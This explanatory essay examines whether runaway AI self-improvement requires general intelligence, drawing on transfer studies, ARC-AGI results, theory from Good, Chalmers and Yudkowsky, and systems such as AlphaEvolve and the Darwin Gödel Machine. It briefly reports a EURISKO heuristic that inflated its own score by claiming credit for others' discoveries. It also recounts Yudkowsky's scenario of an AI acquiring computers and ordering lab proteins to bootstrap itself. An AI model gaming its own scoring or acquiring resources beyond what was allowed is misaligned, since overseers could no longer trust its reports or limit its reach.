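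Broad data alone do not produce general ability either. A spam filter can train on the same emails as a language model, but it only needs to learn what separates spam from other mail. General ability grew where the data covered many kinds of human activity and the objective rewarded a model for learning almost all of it. Most of the factory systems and weapons in the first premise have neither such data nor such an objective. The forecast is therefore safe for a welding robot or a tank recogniser trained on its own, but it is wrong as a general rule about narrow objectives.

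### Transfer between tasks

Transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. It matters to developers because reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. If the gains carried over to law or medicine, developers could improve a model in those fields without checking legal or medical answers.

Training a model on code early seems to help it. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained comparable models with and without program code in their initial data. Including code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% on world knowledge.

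Skills learned through reinforcement learning can also carry over to neighbouring fields. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Tian Xie and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Its score rose by 125%, from a low base, on a hard American school mathematics contest and by 38% on an easier one. The training contained no mathematics problems, but both kinds of task involve long chains of deduction.

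In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. They found that most of the models that had improved at mathematics did not improve much elsewhere. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while reinforcement learning produced gains that spread to other fields.

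Tianzhe Chu and colleagues found the same contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), where they changed the rules after training. In one task, models that had learned to navigate city streets from written compass directions such as "north" then had to follow "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps under the changed rules from 81% to 92%, while imitation lowered it to 1%. In a card game, reinforcement learning helped much less, with a rise from 11.5% to 15%. Both tests kept the same task and changed only its rules, which is a smaller change than going from mathematics to law.

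Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Their results suggest a limit to transfer between fields. Models improved in mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text they first learn from, even when the reinforcement learning was in another field. They improved in logic, simulation and tables only when trained on problems from the same field.

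One explanation is that reinforcement learning often brings out abilities a model already has. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random rather than for correct answers. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards mostly failed to improve other families of models. Since many transfer studies use Qwen models, some of the transfer they report may be existing knowledge becoming easier to use.

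All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they don't show how much transfer occurs at the largest scale. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This doesn't settle the question, because either strong transfer or training on many more kinds of task would produce such a trend.

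### Accumulation

A developer who cannot rely on transfer can train a model on each task directly. An early example was DeepMind's Gato (2022), a single network that learned 604 tasks, including playing video games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450 of them. Gato was broad mainly because its developers had collected so many tasks.

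Language-model developers now do something similar with reinforcement-learning environments. Each is a practice workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or an accounting program, with tasks and an automatic check of the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek used more than 1,800 largely machine-generated environments to train DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025). The news site *The Information* reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

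DeepSeek also tested transfer directly by training one version of its model only on these varied artificial tasks. The model improved on outside tests that required it to use unfamiliar software tools, while reinforcement learning on coding and web search alone brought no improvement on the same tests. The variety of the tasks therefore mattered in itself, and the model learned something from them that it could use elsewhere.

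Epoch AI regards the heavy spending on specialised data as stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, since companies that could rely on transfer would have less reason to buy training environments for each industry. But it also notes that the spending would make sense if training on these environments transfers very well. Epoch sees no limit in principle to including every kind of task in training. In a contingent world, however, companies have to pay for each improvement, so broad progress continues only while they keep investing.

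Of these routes, accumulation most undermines the second premise, because it lets developers use the products of narrow work to train a more general system. A logistics company might build a simulated warehouse with an automatic score to train its scheduling system. That system will never do anything but scheduling, but a developer could buy the simulation and add it to a thousand others used for training. A military simulator could be reused in the same way.

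### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Sceptics can accept all this and still deny that it amounts to general intelligence. A model that has imitated nearly everything people write down and practised in thousands of environments may have a vast number of skills but little ability to learn new ones. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac concluded that language models show "achievement" more than intelligence. They compared this achievement to crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge, and found little sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem.

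Early results on ARC-AGI supported the sceptics. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version, and four years later GPT-4o, which took far more investment, scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing. But when ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans could solve all of it and the best AI scored 0.26%.

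That gap closed within six months, at least for the leading models:

| Model | Date tested (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
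| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had nearly mastered the grid puzzles but could do almost nothing in the games. This fits the sceptics' view that a high score on a supposed test of general reasoning can reflect skill at that kind of test rather than general reasoning. GPT-6 and its successors are harder to explain this way because they were good at both, although developers had known the format of the games since March and could have trained on similar ones.

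GPT-6 Astra also did well by Chollet's standard, which is how much experience a learner needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan its moves. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people.

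The result depended heavily on memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected, its best score was 62.7%. With OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. Astra was efficient in moves, but that run was expensive. It cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid human participants roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, ARC Prize calls the result progress towards generalisation but does not call Astra AGI.

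New mathematics also tests models on unfamiliar problems, and the evidence there fits the sceptical view poorly. A model cannot find a proof in its training data if nobody has written one, so results such as the Navier–Stokes proof require more than repeating known solutions. However, mathematics is one of the fields in which developers train models most intensively.

Tests on ordinary work support the sceptics more strongly. Epoch gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that people would have had to reject or revise all of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models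 tested in November met the standard, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

The models did better at well-defined tasks than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. The ARC grids also test the ability to pick up a pattern from examples, and Fable 5.1 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90% on the second. But each grid puzzle has a single rule that fits all its examples exactly, while a designer following a house style has no such rule and has to judge which features of the old charts matter for the new one.

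## Why would runaway self-improvement need general ability?

The third premise, that runaway self-improvement needs general intelligence, resembles an argument that I. J. Good made sixty years ago. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He then reasoned in four steps:

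1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.

Good begins with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. An athlete who could beat everyone at every sport would win the London Marathon, but the person who wins it may be bad at tennis. Good's argument shows at most that general superiority would be enough for an intelligence explosion. The third premise makes a different claim, that general ability is necessary.

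Good had described the same process in 1959, as Muehlhauser (2012) notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, but he required only a machine that could design a better one at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called Good's later, stronger condition "sufficient, but far more than necessary" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He wrote that an AI might be superb at computer science and still not be very good at manipulating people.

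The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a similarly broad condition in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining superintelligence as greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains of interest. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) rejects Bostrom's conclusions but agrees with Yudkowsky that only domains that help to raise intelligence matter for an intelligence explosion.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

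Good did not explain why a machine that is better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, supplied this step in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines humans can design. Because it is a better designer than humans, it can design a machine better than any of those, including itself.

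For the process to continue beyond one generation, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor that is 10% more capable, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. But if the gains keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never reaches 22%.

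Chalmers then restated the argument without using intelligence at all. He replaced it with any "self-amplifying" capacity, which he labelled G. A capacity is self-amplifying for humans if it meets two conditions:

- Humans can create systems that have more of G than they have themselves.
- Among the systems that follow, an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.

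If both hold, G grows without limit unless something intervenes, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers's example of G is programming ability, which is much narrower than general intelligence.

If programming skill grew a thousandfold and nothing else improved, the result would be an excellent programmer that could not plan a war or run a laboratory. Chalmers therefore adds that G must be correlated with some other capacity that people care about, such as skill at science. The correlation can be loose, and it is enough if better programmers are better at building other systems that do science. General ability could then be a product of runaway self-improvement rather than something the process needs at the start.

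Chalmers also noted that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level overall, if it could design a better one. He was cautious about whether such systems exist, because humans are the clearest case of a designer that might set off the process. His analysis shows that the third premise is not true by logic alone, though it could still be true in practice if no narrow capacity amplifies itself.

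### Practical reasons for generality

Runaway self-improvement may need general ability partly because AI research involves many different kinds of task. Someone developing a language model may have to choose a promising idea, write the code, find data, work out why a training run failed and persuade a manager to fund a bigger one. If a machine does only the coding, people still have to do the rest, which limits how fast the project can go. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, they did better at well-defined tasks than at those requiring judgement, which suggests that the different parts of a research job do not all become automatable at the same time.

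This is a good argument for breadth, but only as much as AI research requires. Improving a language model does not require the ability to fold laundry or argue a case in court. A single system also does not have to do everything, since several specialised ones might cover the work between them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) attributes this alternative to Eric Drexler.

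A narrow improver may also run out of improvements to make in its own field. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so engineers can run it on its own code to get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler applies the same optimisations, so running it on the same code again produces the same program, and the improvement stops after one round.

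Yudkowsky's scenario for an intelligence explosion shows how a broader AI might keep improving itself beyond the limits of one field. The AI first rewrites its software and acquires more computers. When those gains run out, it works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery that can make faster processors. These steps require programming, biology and engineering, so an AI confined to any one of them would stop. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can master a single stage, but it is harder to imagine an AI moving from one stage to the next without general ability.

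Being good at a task is also different from being able to get better at it. Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that people who expect a singularity confuse the two. A chess engine can beat every human without being able to write a better chess engine. This rules out most narrow systems as a source of runaway improvement because they have the wrong skill, not because they are narrow. Walsh's objection would not apply to a system that was good only at designing AI.

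Yudkowsky introduced the term "seed AI" for a system that becomes more intelligent mainly by improving itself. The encyclopedia article *Recursive self-improvement* quotes Bostrom's description of it as a variation on Turing's "child machine", which would start with a simple mind and learn as a child does. A seed AI need not start with adult human abilities, but it must become better at improving itself. LessWrong's *Recursive self-improvement* predicted that this would be harder for neural networks than for systems designed for the purpose. That prediction may yet prove right, but most current attempts at self-improvement use neural networks.

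Natural selection has no general intelligence or foresight, yet it produced humans through random mutation and recombination. Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate that this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms, more than any laboratory could test. A cleverer search could succeed with far fewer attempts. But he thought an AI might contribute very little to its own improvement until it could do computer science about as well as people, just as mice would be bad at redesigning mice.

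His median guess was that an explosion would take much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than a fast machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, working on many problems at once. He said this guess rested mostly on ignorance. Even his upper limit, a brilliant computer scientist, falls short of Good's machine, which surpasses everyone at everything.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

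Some of the knowledge behind AI is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully explain it, as a cyclist can balance without being able to say how. It is also spread across many organisations. In chip manufacture, for example, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. The mirrors in those machines come from the German company Zeiss, and TSMC in Taiwan uses the machines to make most of the world's most advanced chips. Engineers at each company have learned from years of failed batches how to adjust their part of the process. An AI that had read every published paper on chips would still lack much of this experience.

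Yudkowsky describes a related view, which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, no single person or firm contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and neither would an AI as capable as a human. Most AI progress would still come from the world economy, and any one machine's work on itself would matter little. Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull ahead, mainly because he thought the returns to self-improvement would be very large. He conceded that progress would be more likely to stay spread across many projects if they shared improvements freely, as developers of open-source chess programs do.

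These are serious difficulties for a machine working alone, but general intelligence would not remove them. A brilliant person new to chip making would not know how to run a chip factory. The people who design language models cannot make chips either, but they have made rapid progress by buying them. An AI that improved only software could do the same. As long as software alone yielded large enough gains, the AI could keep improving itself without making chips, which is why Yudkowsky's scenario begins with software.

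So the practical arguments support a weaker claim than the third premise. Runaway self-improvement probably needs more breadth than a tank recogniser or a compiler has, and it may need access to many people and firms. None of the arguments shows that it needs the whole range of human abilities.

### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

Two other arguments hold that self-improvement has a threshold below which it must fail. The older comes from von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Factories usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things have evolved into more complex ones. He concluded that there was a critical size. Machines below it build simpler machines, so the line degenerates, while those above it can build machines that are equally or more complex, and the process can, in his words, "become explosive". Zhang,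 Yuan and Zhang (2026) quote his reasoning in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

His self-reproducing machine floats in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts. It has four components:

- a builder, which can assemble any machine from a blueprint
- a copier, which duplicates blueprints without interpreting them
- a controller, which operates the other two
- a blueprint of the builder, copier and controller.

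The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint. It then has the builder assemble a new builder, copier and controller, and attaches the copy to them. Von Neumann's design uses the blueprint twice, once as instructions to follow and once as marks to copy. The blueprint therefore doesn't need to contain a picture of itself, which would need a smaller picture inside it, and so on forever.

An engineer can add another part to the machine and to its blueprint, and all the machine's descendants will inherit it. They will also inherit random changes to that section of the blueprint. Most of these changes will be useless or harmful, but some may help, so a line of machines can become more complex through mutation and selection.

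The design proves that a machine can, in principle, reproduce itself exactly and pass on changes, so a machine need not be simpler than the one that built it. But it does not establish a measurable critical size, because von Neumann never precisely defined "complication", which he described loosely as the potential to do things. It also proves nothing about intelligence, since a machine could copy itself forever without becoming more intelligent. For AI, the threshold suggests only by analogy that self-improvement might fade out below some level of ability and build up above it.

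The analogy gives little support to the third premise. Von Neumann's builder can build whatever a blueprint describes, but it has no other abilities. Zhang and colleagues also mention simple loops, designed later by Christopher Langton and others, that reproduce themselves without a universal builder. These loops lack the open-ended growth that made von Neumann's machine interesting, so the generality that mattered was the ability to build many kinds of successor.

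### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation and the changes it might make to itself. They call this capacity introspection, and their definition does not require consciousness.

One argument starts from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. It applies to any procedure f that turns the code of one program into the code of another and always finishes. For every such f, some program e behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes from e. In effect, a program can work with its own complete code. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own code.

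Zhang and colleagues choose an f that does three things to a program x:

f(x) = M(V(S(x)))

S simulates x for a limited number of steps, V evaluates the result, and M uses the evaluation to modify the code of x. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to itself. Its output is a modified program, which can repeat the process. From this construction, Zhang and colleagues derive several results:

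- Starting from a program of the right form, a finite series of modifications can reach any other program.
- A finite, self-contained program that can direct a complete modification of itself must contain a description of its whole working part, as well as an interpreter for that description.
- No general method can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement.

The limited simulation gets round the last difficulty by judging only what a program does within a fixed number of steps.

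These results concern what a program can turn into, not whether it gets better. In one supporting proof, a program works through every possible version of part of its code in order of length and accepts each one, good or bad. The threshold itself is a conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the introspective structure. Zhang and colleagues state that even this would not guarantee rising performance.

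Extending the argument from these programs to language models relies on analogy. Zhang and colleagues think no one has shown that current models cross the threshold, partly because a model's parameters take up far more space than the text it can process at once, so it cannot read them all. They therefore consider an agent to be modifying itself only partially if it rewrites the software around its model but not the model itself.

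The necessity theorem does not apply to a self-improvement loop that runs through a whole research organisation, because such a loop is not a self-contained program. An AI agent in the loop could train and test its successor without reading its own parameters. Human researchers have improved language models for years without a complete description of either the models or their own brains.

Even if the conjecture is true and runaway improvement requires self-knowledge, a system can have self-knowledge without general intelligence. A quine, for example, contains a complete description of itself but can only print it. The conjecture therefore leaves open how many other things the system must be able to do.

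### Would general ability be enough?

Some critics doubt that even a fully general machine could achieve runaway self-improvement, because improvements become harder to find. If they are right, that doesn't support the third premise, which is about what runaway self-improvement needs. But the conclusion of the original argument would still hold, because no AI, narrow or general, would carry the risk.

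Walsh argues that an AI could improve itself infinitely many times while its total gain stayed bounded, as in the example where each gain is half the previous one. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but replied that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example was Turing, who helped to create the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence for the proportionality thesis, because Turing worked among many other talented people and the comparison covers only one generation.

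Another reply relies on speed. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a human, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Walsh answers that a dog would not beat a decent chess player however fast it thought. This is a fair objection to speed alone, but a much weaker one if the machine already thinks as well as a good researcher. Speed would not remove a limit on the machine's intelligence, but the machine would reach that limit sooner, and a thousand years of research in a day could be dangerous even if the machine never became any cleverer.

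Benthall's objection starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement:

rate of growth = (aI + b) ÷ R

Here I is the system's intelligence, aI is its own effort, b is the effort of outside researchers and R is recalcitrance. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that R might rise as the easy improvements run out. If R rises linearly with I, intelligence eventually grows by a fixed amount each year.

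To show why R might rise, Benthall considers prediction, which he regards as an essential part of intelligence. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limits of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence. To improve further, it needs more hardware or better data, both of which have to come from outside.

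These limits are real, but Benthall does not show that they are close. Perfectly accurate prediction would take far more computing power than any real system has, so better approximations could bring large gains for a long time. A research company can also give an AI data and chips and let it run experiments, so the AI does not have to be isolated. Benthall did not consider his model a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

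Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), meaning that the further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they applied this to AI by arguing that human-level software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. They thought this understanding of the brain would not arrive by 2045 without a massive acceleration in science.

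Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can copy and simulate systems they do not understand. Developers have since supported the general point by a different route, obtaining broad abilities by training networks on text without a detailed theory of the brain or human thought. The complexity brake has therefore held up poorly as a forecast of how AI would have to be built, as has Good's belief that designers would need to learn more about the brain or human thought.

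AI research itself could still slow down if each advance requires more specialised knowledge than the last. Human scientists divide the work among more and more specialists, who then struggle to follow one another's fields. A machine with expert knowledge of many fields would have less trouble combining them. General ability might therefore reduce the slowdown, although it would not make the remaining discoveries any easier to test.

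## What happened when AI systems were set to improve AI?

Researchers have been building programs to improve AI since the 1970s, so the third premise can be compared with experience as well as theory. Most of the recent programs contain a general-purpose model, which the early ones lacked. None has led to runaway self-improvement, but they stopped for different reasons.

### EURISKO and self-play

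In 1976, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on EURISKO, a program made up of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics described how to change others, so the program could in principle become better at improving itself. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it led to something useful. Lenat recalled that the program produced nothing good for five years. Then he used it to design a fleet for a 1981 national tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller. EURISKO simulated battles overnight, and Lenat discarded its bad ideas in the morning. Its fleet of small, slow, heavily armed ships won, and another of its fleets won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave the program 40% of the credit and himself 60%.

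EURISKO was less successful at improving its own rules. One heuristic raised its own worth by listing itself as a co-discoverer of ideas that already scored highly. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown traced a deeper problem to the way the program represented ideas. In Lenat's previous program, which explored mathematics, a small change to a definition often gave another meaningful definition, but a small change to one of EURISKO's long heuristics usually gave nonsense. Lenat rewrote the heuristics in shorter pieces that could still make sense after small changes, but in doing so he decided in advance which kinds of change were likely to work.

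DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) improved a neural network instead of written rules. The network estimated which moves in a Go position were promising and who would win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead, which usually produced better moves than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game, and the better network made the next search stronger. The rules of Go determined the winner, so no human had to judge. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* compares AlphaGo Zero's progress over a few days to a human lifetime of improvement.

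After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Progress then slowed, and it took a larger network and 40 days of training to beat the best earlier version, by 89 games to 11. People had designed the learning algorithm, as *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes, and it stayed the same throughout, so AlphaGo Zero got better at playing Go but not at learning it. In 2019 David Wu's program KataGo learned the game with about a fiftieth of the computing power of comparable systems because Wu had improved the network design and the training method, which AlphaGo Zero had no means of doing for itself.

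### Searching for better learning methods

Other projects worked directly on the design of AI systems. Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layers and connections. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google built a well-known version in 2016, in which one network proposed designs for image-recognition networks and was rewarded according to how accurate each design was after training. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors. The best one misclassified 3.65% of test images, only 0.09 percentage points fewer than the best comparable human design. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same options that later search systems used. This did about as well as the leading search methods, so the people who had chosen the options deserved much of the credit.

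Google's AutoML-Zero (2020) searched a far larger range of algorithms. It started with empty programs and built learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, keeping those that classified small images best. It rediscovered how to train a small neural network, and its best program did slightly better than a simple hand-designed one, but most of what it found was already in textbooks. Good algorithms are extremely rare among possible programs, so the search had to test huge numbers of candidates on tiny tasks.

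In 2023, a related search produced a new optimiser, Lion. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Lion cut the computing needed to train one large image model by up to a factor of five, but on language models it was only about as good as the usual optimiser or slightly better. Researchers also had to simplify the program the search had found.

An optimiser can itself be a small network. In 2021 Luke Metz and colleagues started with randomly initialised optimisers and had them train themselves. The optimisers learned slowly at first, but as they improved, they got faster at improving themselves. This feedback loop accelerated for a time even though nothing in it had general ability. The network design and the practice tasks stayed fixed, so the optimisers could become at most as good as that design allowed on those tasks. A later learned optimiser from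 Metz and colleagues, VeLO (2022), took about 4,000 chip-months to train and did poorly on networks with more than about 500 million parameters, which is tiny compared with leading language models.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that account for most of the arithmetic in neural networks. It treated the search as a single-player game in which every move used one multiplication. The school method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in binary arithmetic, where every number is 0 or 1. It also found methods that multiplied some large matrices 10–20% faster on particular chips. Its score was exact and easy to check, but the system could only look for multiplication methods and could not redesign its own network.

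### Chips that AI helps to design

Google uses an AI system to help lay out the chips on which it trains neural networks, which creates a feedback loop. The system only chooses where the large blocks go, and its score combines estimates of wire length, congestion and density. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips and reported wires a few per cent shorter than those in its engineers' layouts.

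Researchers dispute whether Google's chip-layout method beats other automatic methods. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce it and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older search technique, generally did better. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, attached a warning to it while investigating. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier chips, used much less computing power and stopped training too soon. *Nature* removed the warning in 2024. The skipped training is a serious flaw in the comparison, since learning from earlier chips was the point of the method. Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show whether another program could have produced them with fewer resources.

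Even if Google is right, this loop can accelerate only slightly. Layout takes hours, but designing a new chip often takes years, so a chip that ran the layout program twice as fast would hardly make the next chip arrive sooner. The gains do not accumulate either. If the program makes wires 5% shorter than engineers would, the tenth chip has the same 5% advantage as the first.

### The fixed search space

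In all these projects, people decided in advance what the system could change and how the results would be scored. The set of candidates a system can produce is its search space. No search can do better than the best candidate in its space, so progress must eventually level off if the space and the scoring stay fixed. For example, Zoph and Le's system could choose the size of a layer but could not invent a kind of layer outside its search space.

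Widening the search space allows a system to discover more kinds of algorithms, but makes good ones harder to find. AutoML-Zero could in principle express a vast range of learning algorithms, but it had no knowledge of which were worth trying. Narrow systems therefore tended either to exhaust a small space or to search a large one inefficiently. Language models could help with this problem because they are trained on a great deal of code and research and can propose changes that are likely to make sense.

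### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies this idea to programs. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve shows earlier versions and their scores to Google's Gemini models, which propose edits. The evaluator runs the edited programs, and AlphaEvolve saves the promising ones in a database for the next round. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the human sets the goal and the system works out how to reach it.

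AlphaEvolve made four contributions to Google's own computing:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.
- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- Changes to the code for attention, a central operation in language models, made one version of it 32% faster.
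- A rewritten circuit removed unnecessary bits from part of an AI chip, although Google's ordinary design tools also caught this later in the process.

In the second result, Gemini helped to speed up its own training. This made the next training run slightly cheaper, and Google could spend the savings on more training, but it did not make Gemini more capable. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said each round of the feedback loop took months. They suggested training future models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which would improve the models directly.

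The gap between 23% and 1% follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and one component accounts for 20 of them. Making that component twice as fast saves 10 days, and making it ten times as fast saves 18. Removing it entirely leaves 80 days, so the whole run becomes 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 times as fast. No amount of intelligence applied to that component alone can do better. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

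speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the component's share of the running time, and s is how many times faster the component becomes. Google's figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of Gemini's training time, so eliminating it would have made training only 5 or 6% faster.

A system can get past this ceiling by speeding up other components too. If five components take 20 days each, doubling the speed of all five doubles the speed of the run. This requires more breadth than tuning one kernel, but all five jobs may still consist of making code run faster. The ceiling also applies only to speeding up separate parts. A better learning method can shorten the whole run by reducing the amount of training a model needs, as Lion did for an image model.

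AlphaEvolve has since spread to more components. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of its first year, describes it as a regular tool in the design of the company's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna, a customer, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These gains are larger than the 1% of 2025, but a person still had to choose each problem and provide a way to score the answers.

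### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve mostly improves other programs. A second group of systems improves the scaffold, or harness, around a language model. The scaffold is the program that determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and how it checks its work.

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents. The archive keeps mediocre agents too, because a change that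 lowers the test score may make a later improvement possible.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and they learned to make several attempts and choose the best. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. So the improved agents were also somewhat better at making improvements.

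The run changed the scaffold around Claude but not Claude itself. With the finished scaffold, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5%, compared with 19% with the starting scaffold, so the improvements evidently did not depend on one model. But the starting scaffold was deliberately simple, and the final one only matched the best open human-designed agents, so much of the gain came from catching up with known engineering. The run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have gained more, and thought the system was limited by the model inside it.

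People had also written the procedure that told these agents what to fix. In *Hyperagents*, a team that included some of the same researchers made that procedure part of the code the system could edit. This brought no clear advantage over the earlier system in coding, but it helped more on other tasks, such as predicting which papers AI conferences had accepted. The score on that test rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 59% for a version of the earlier system that people had adapted to the task. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format.

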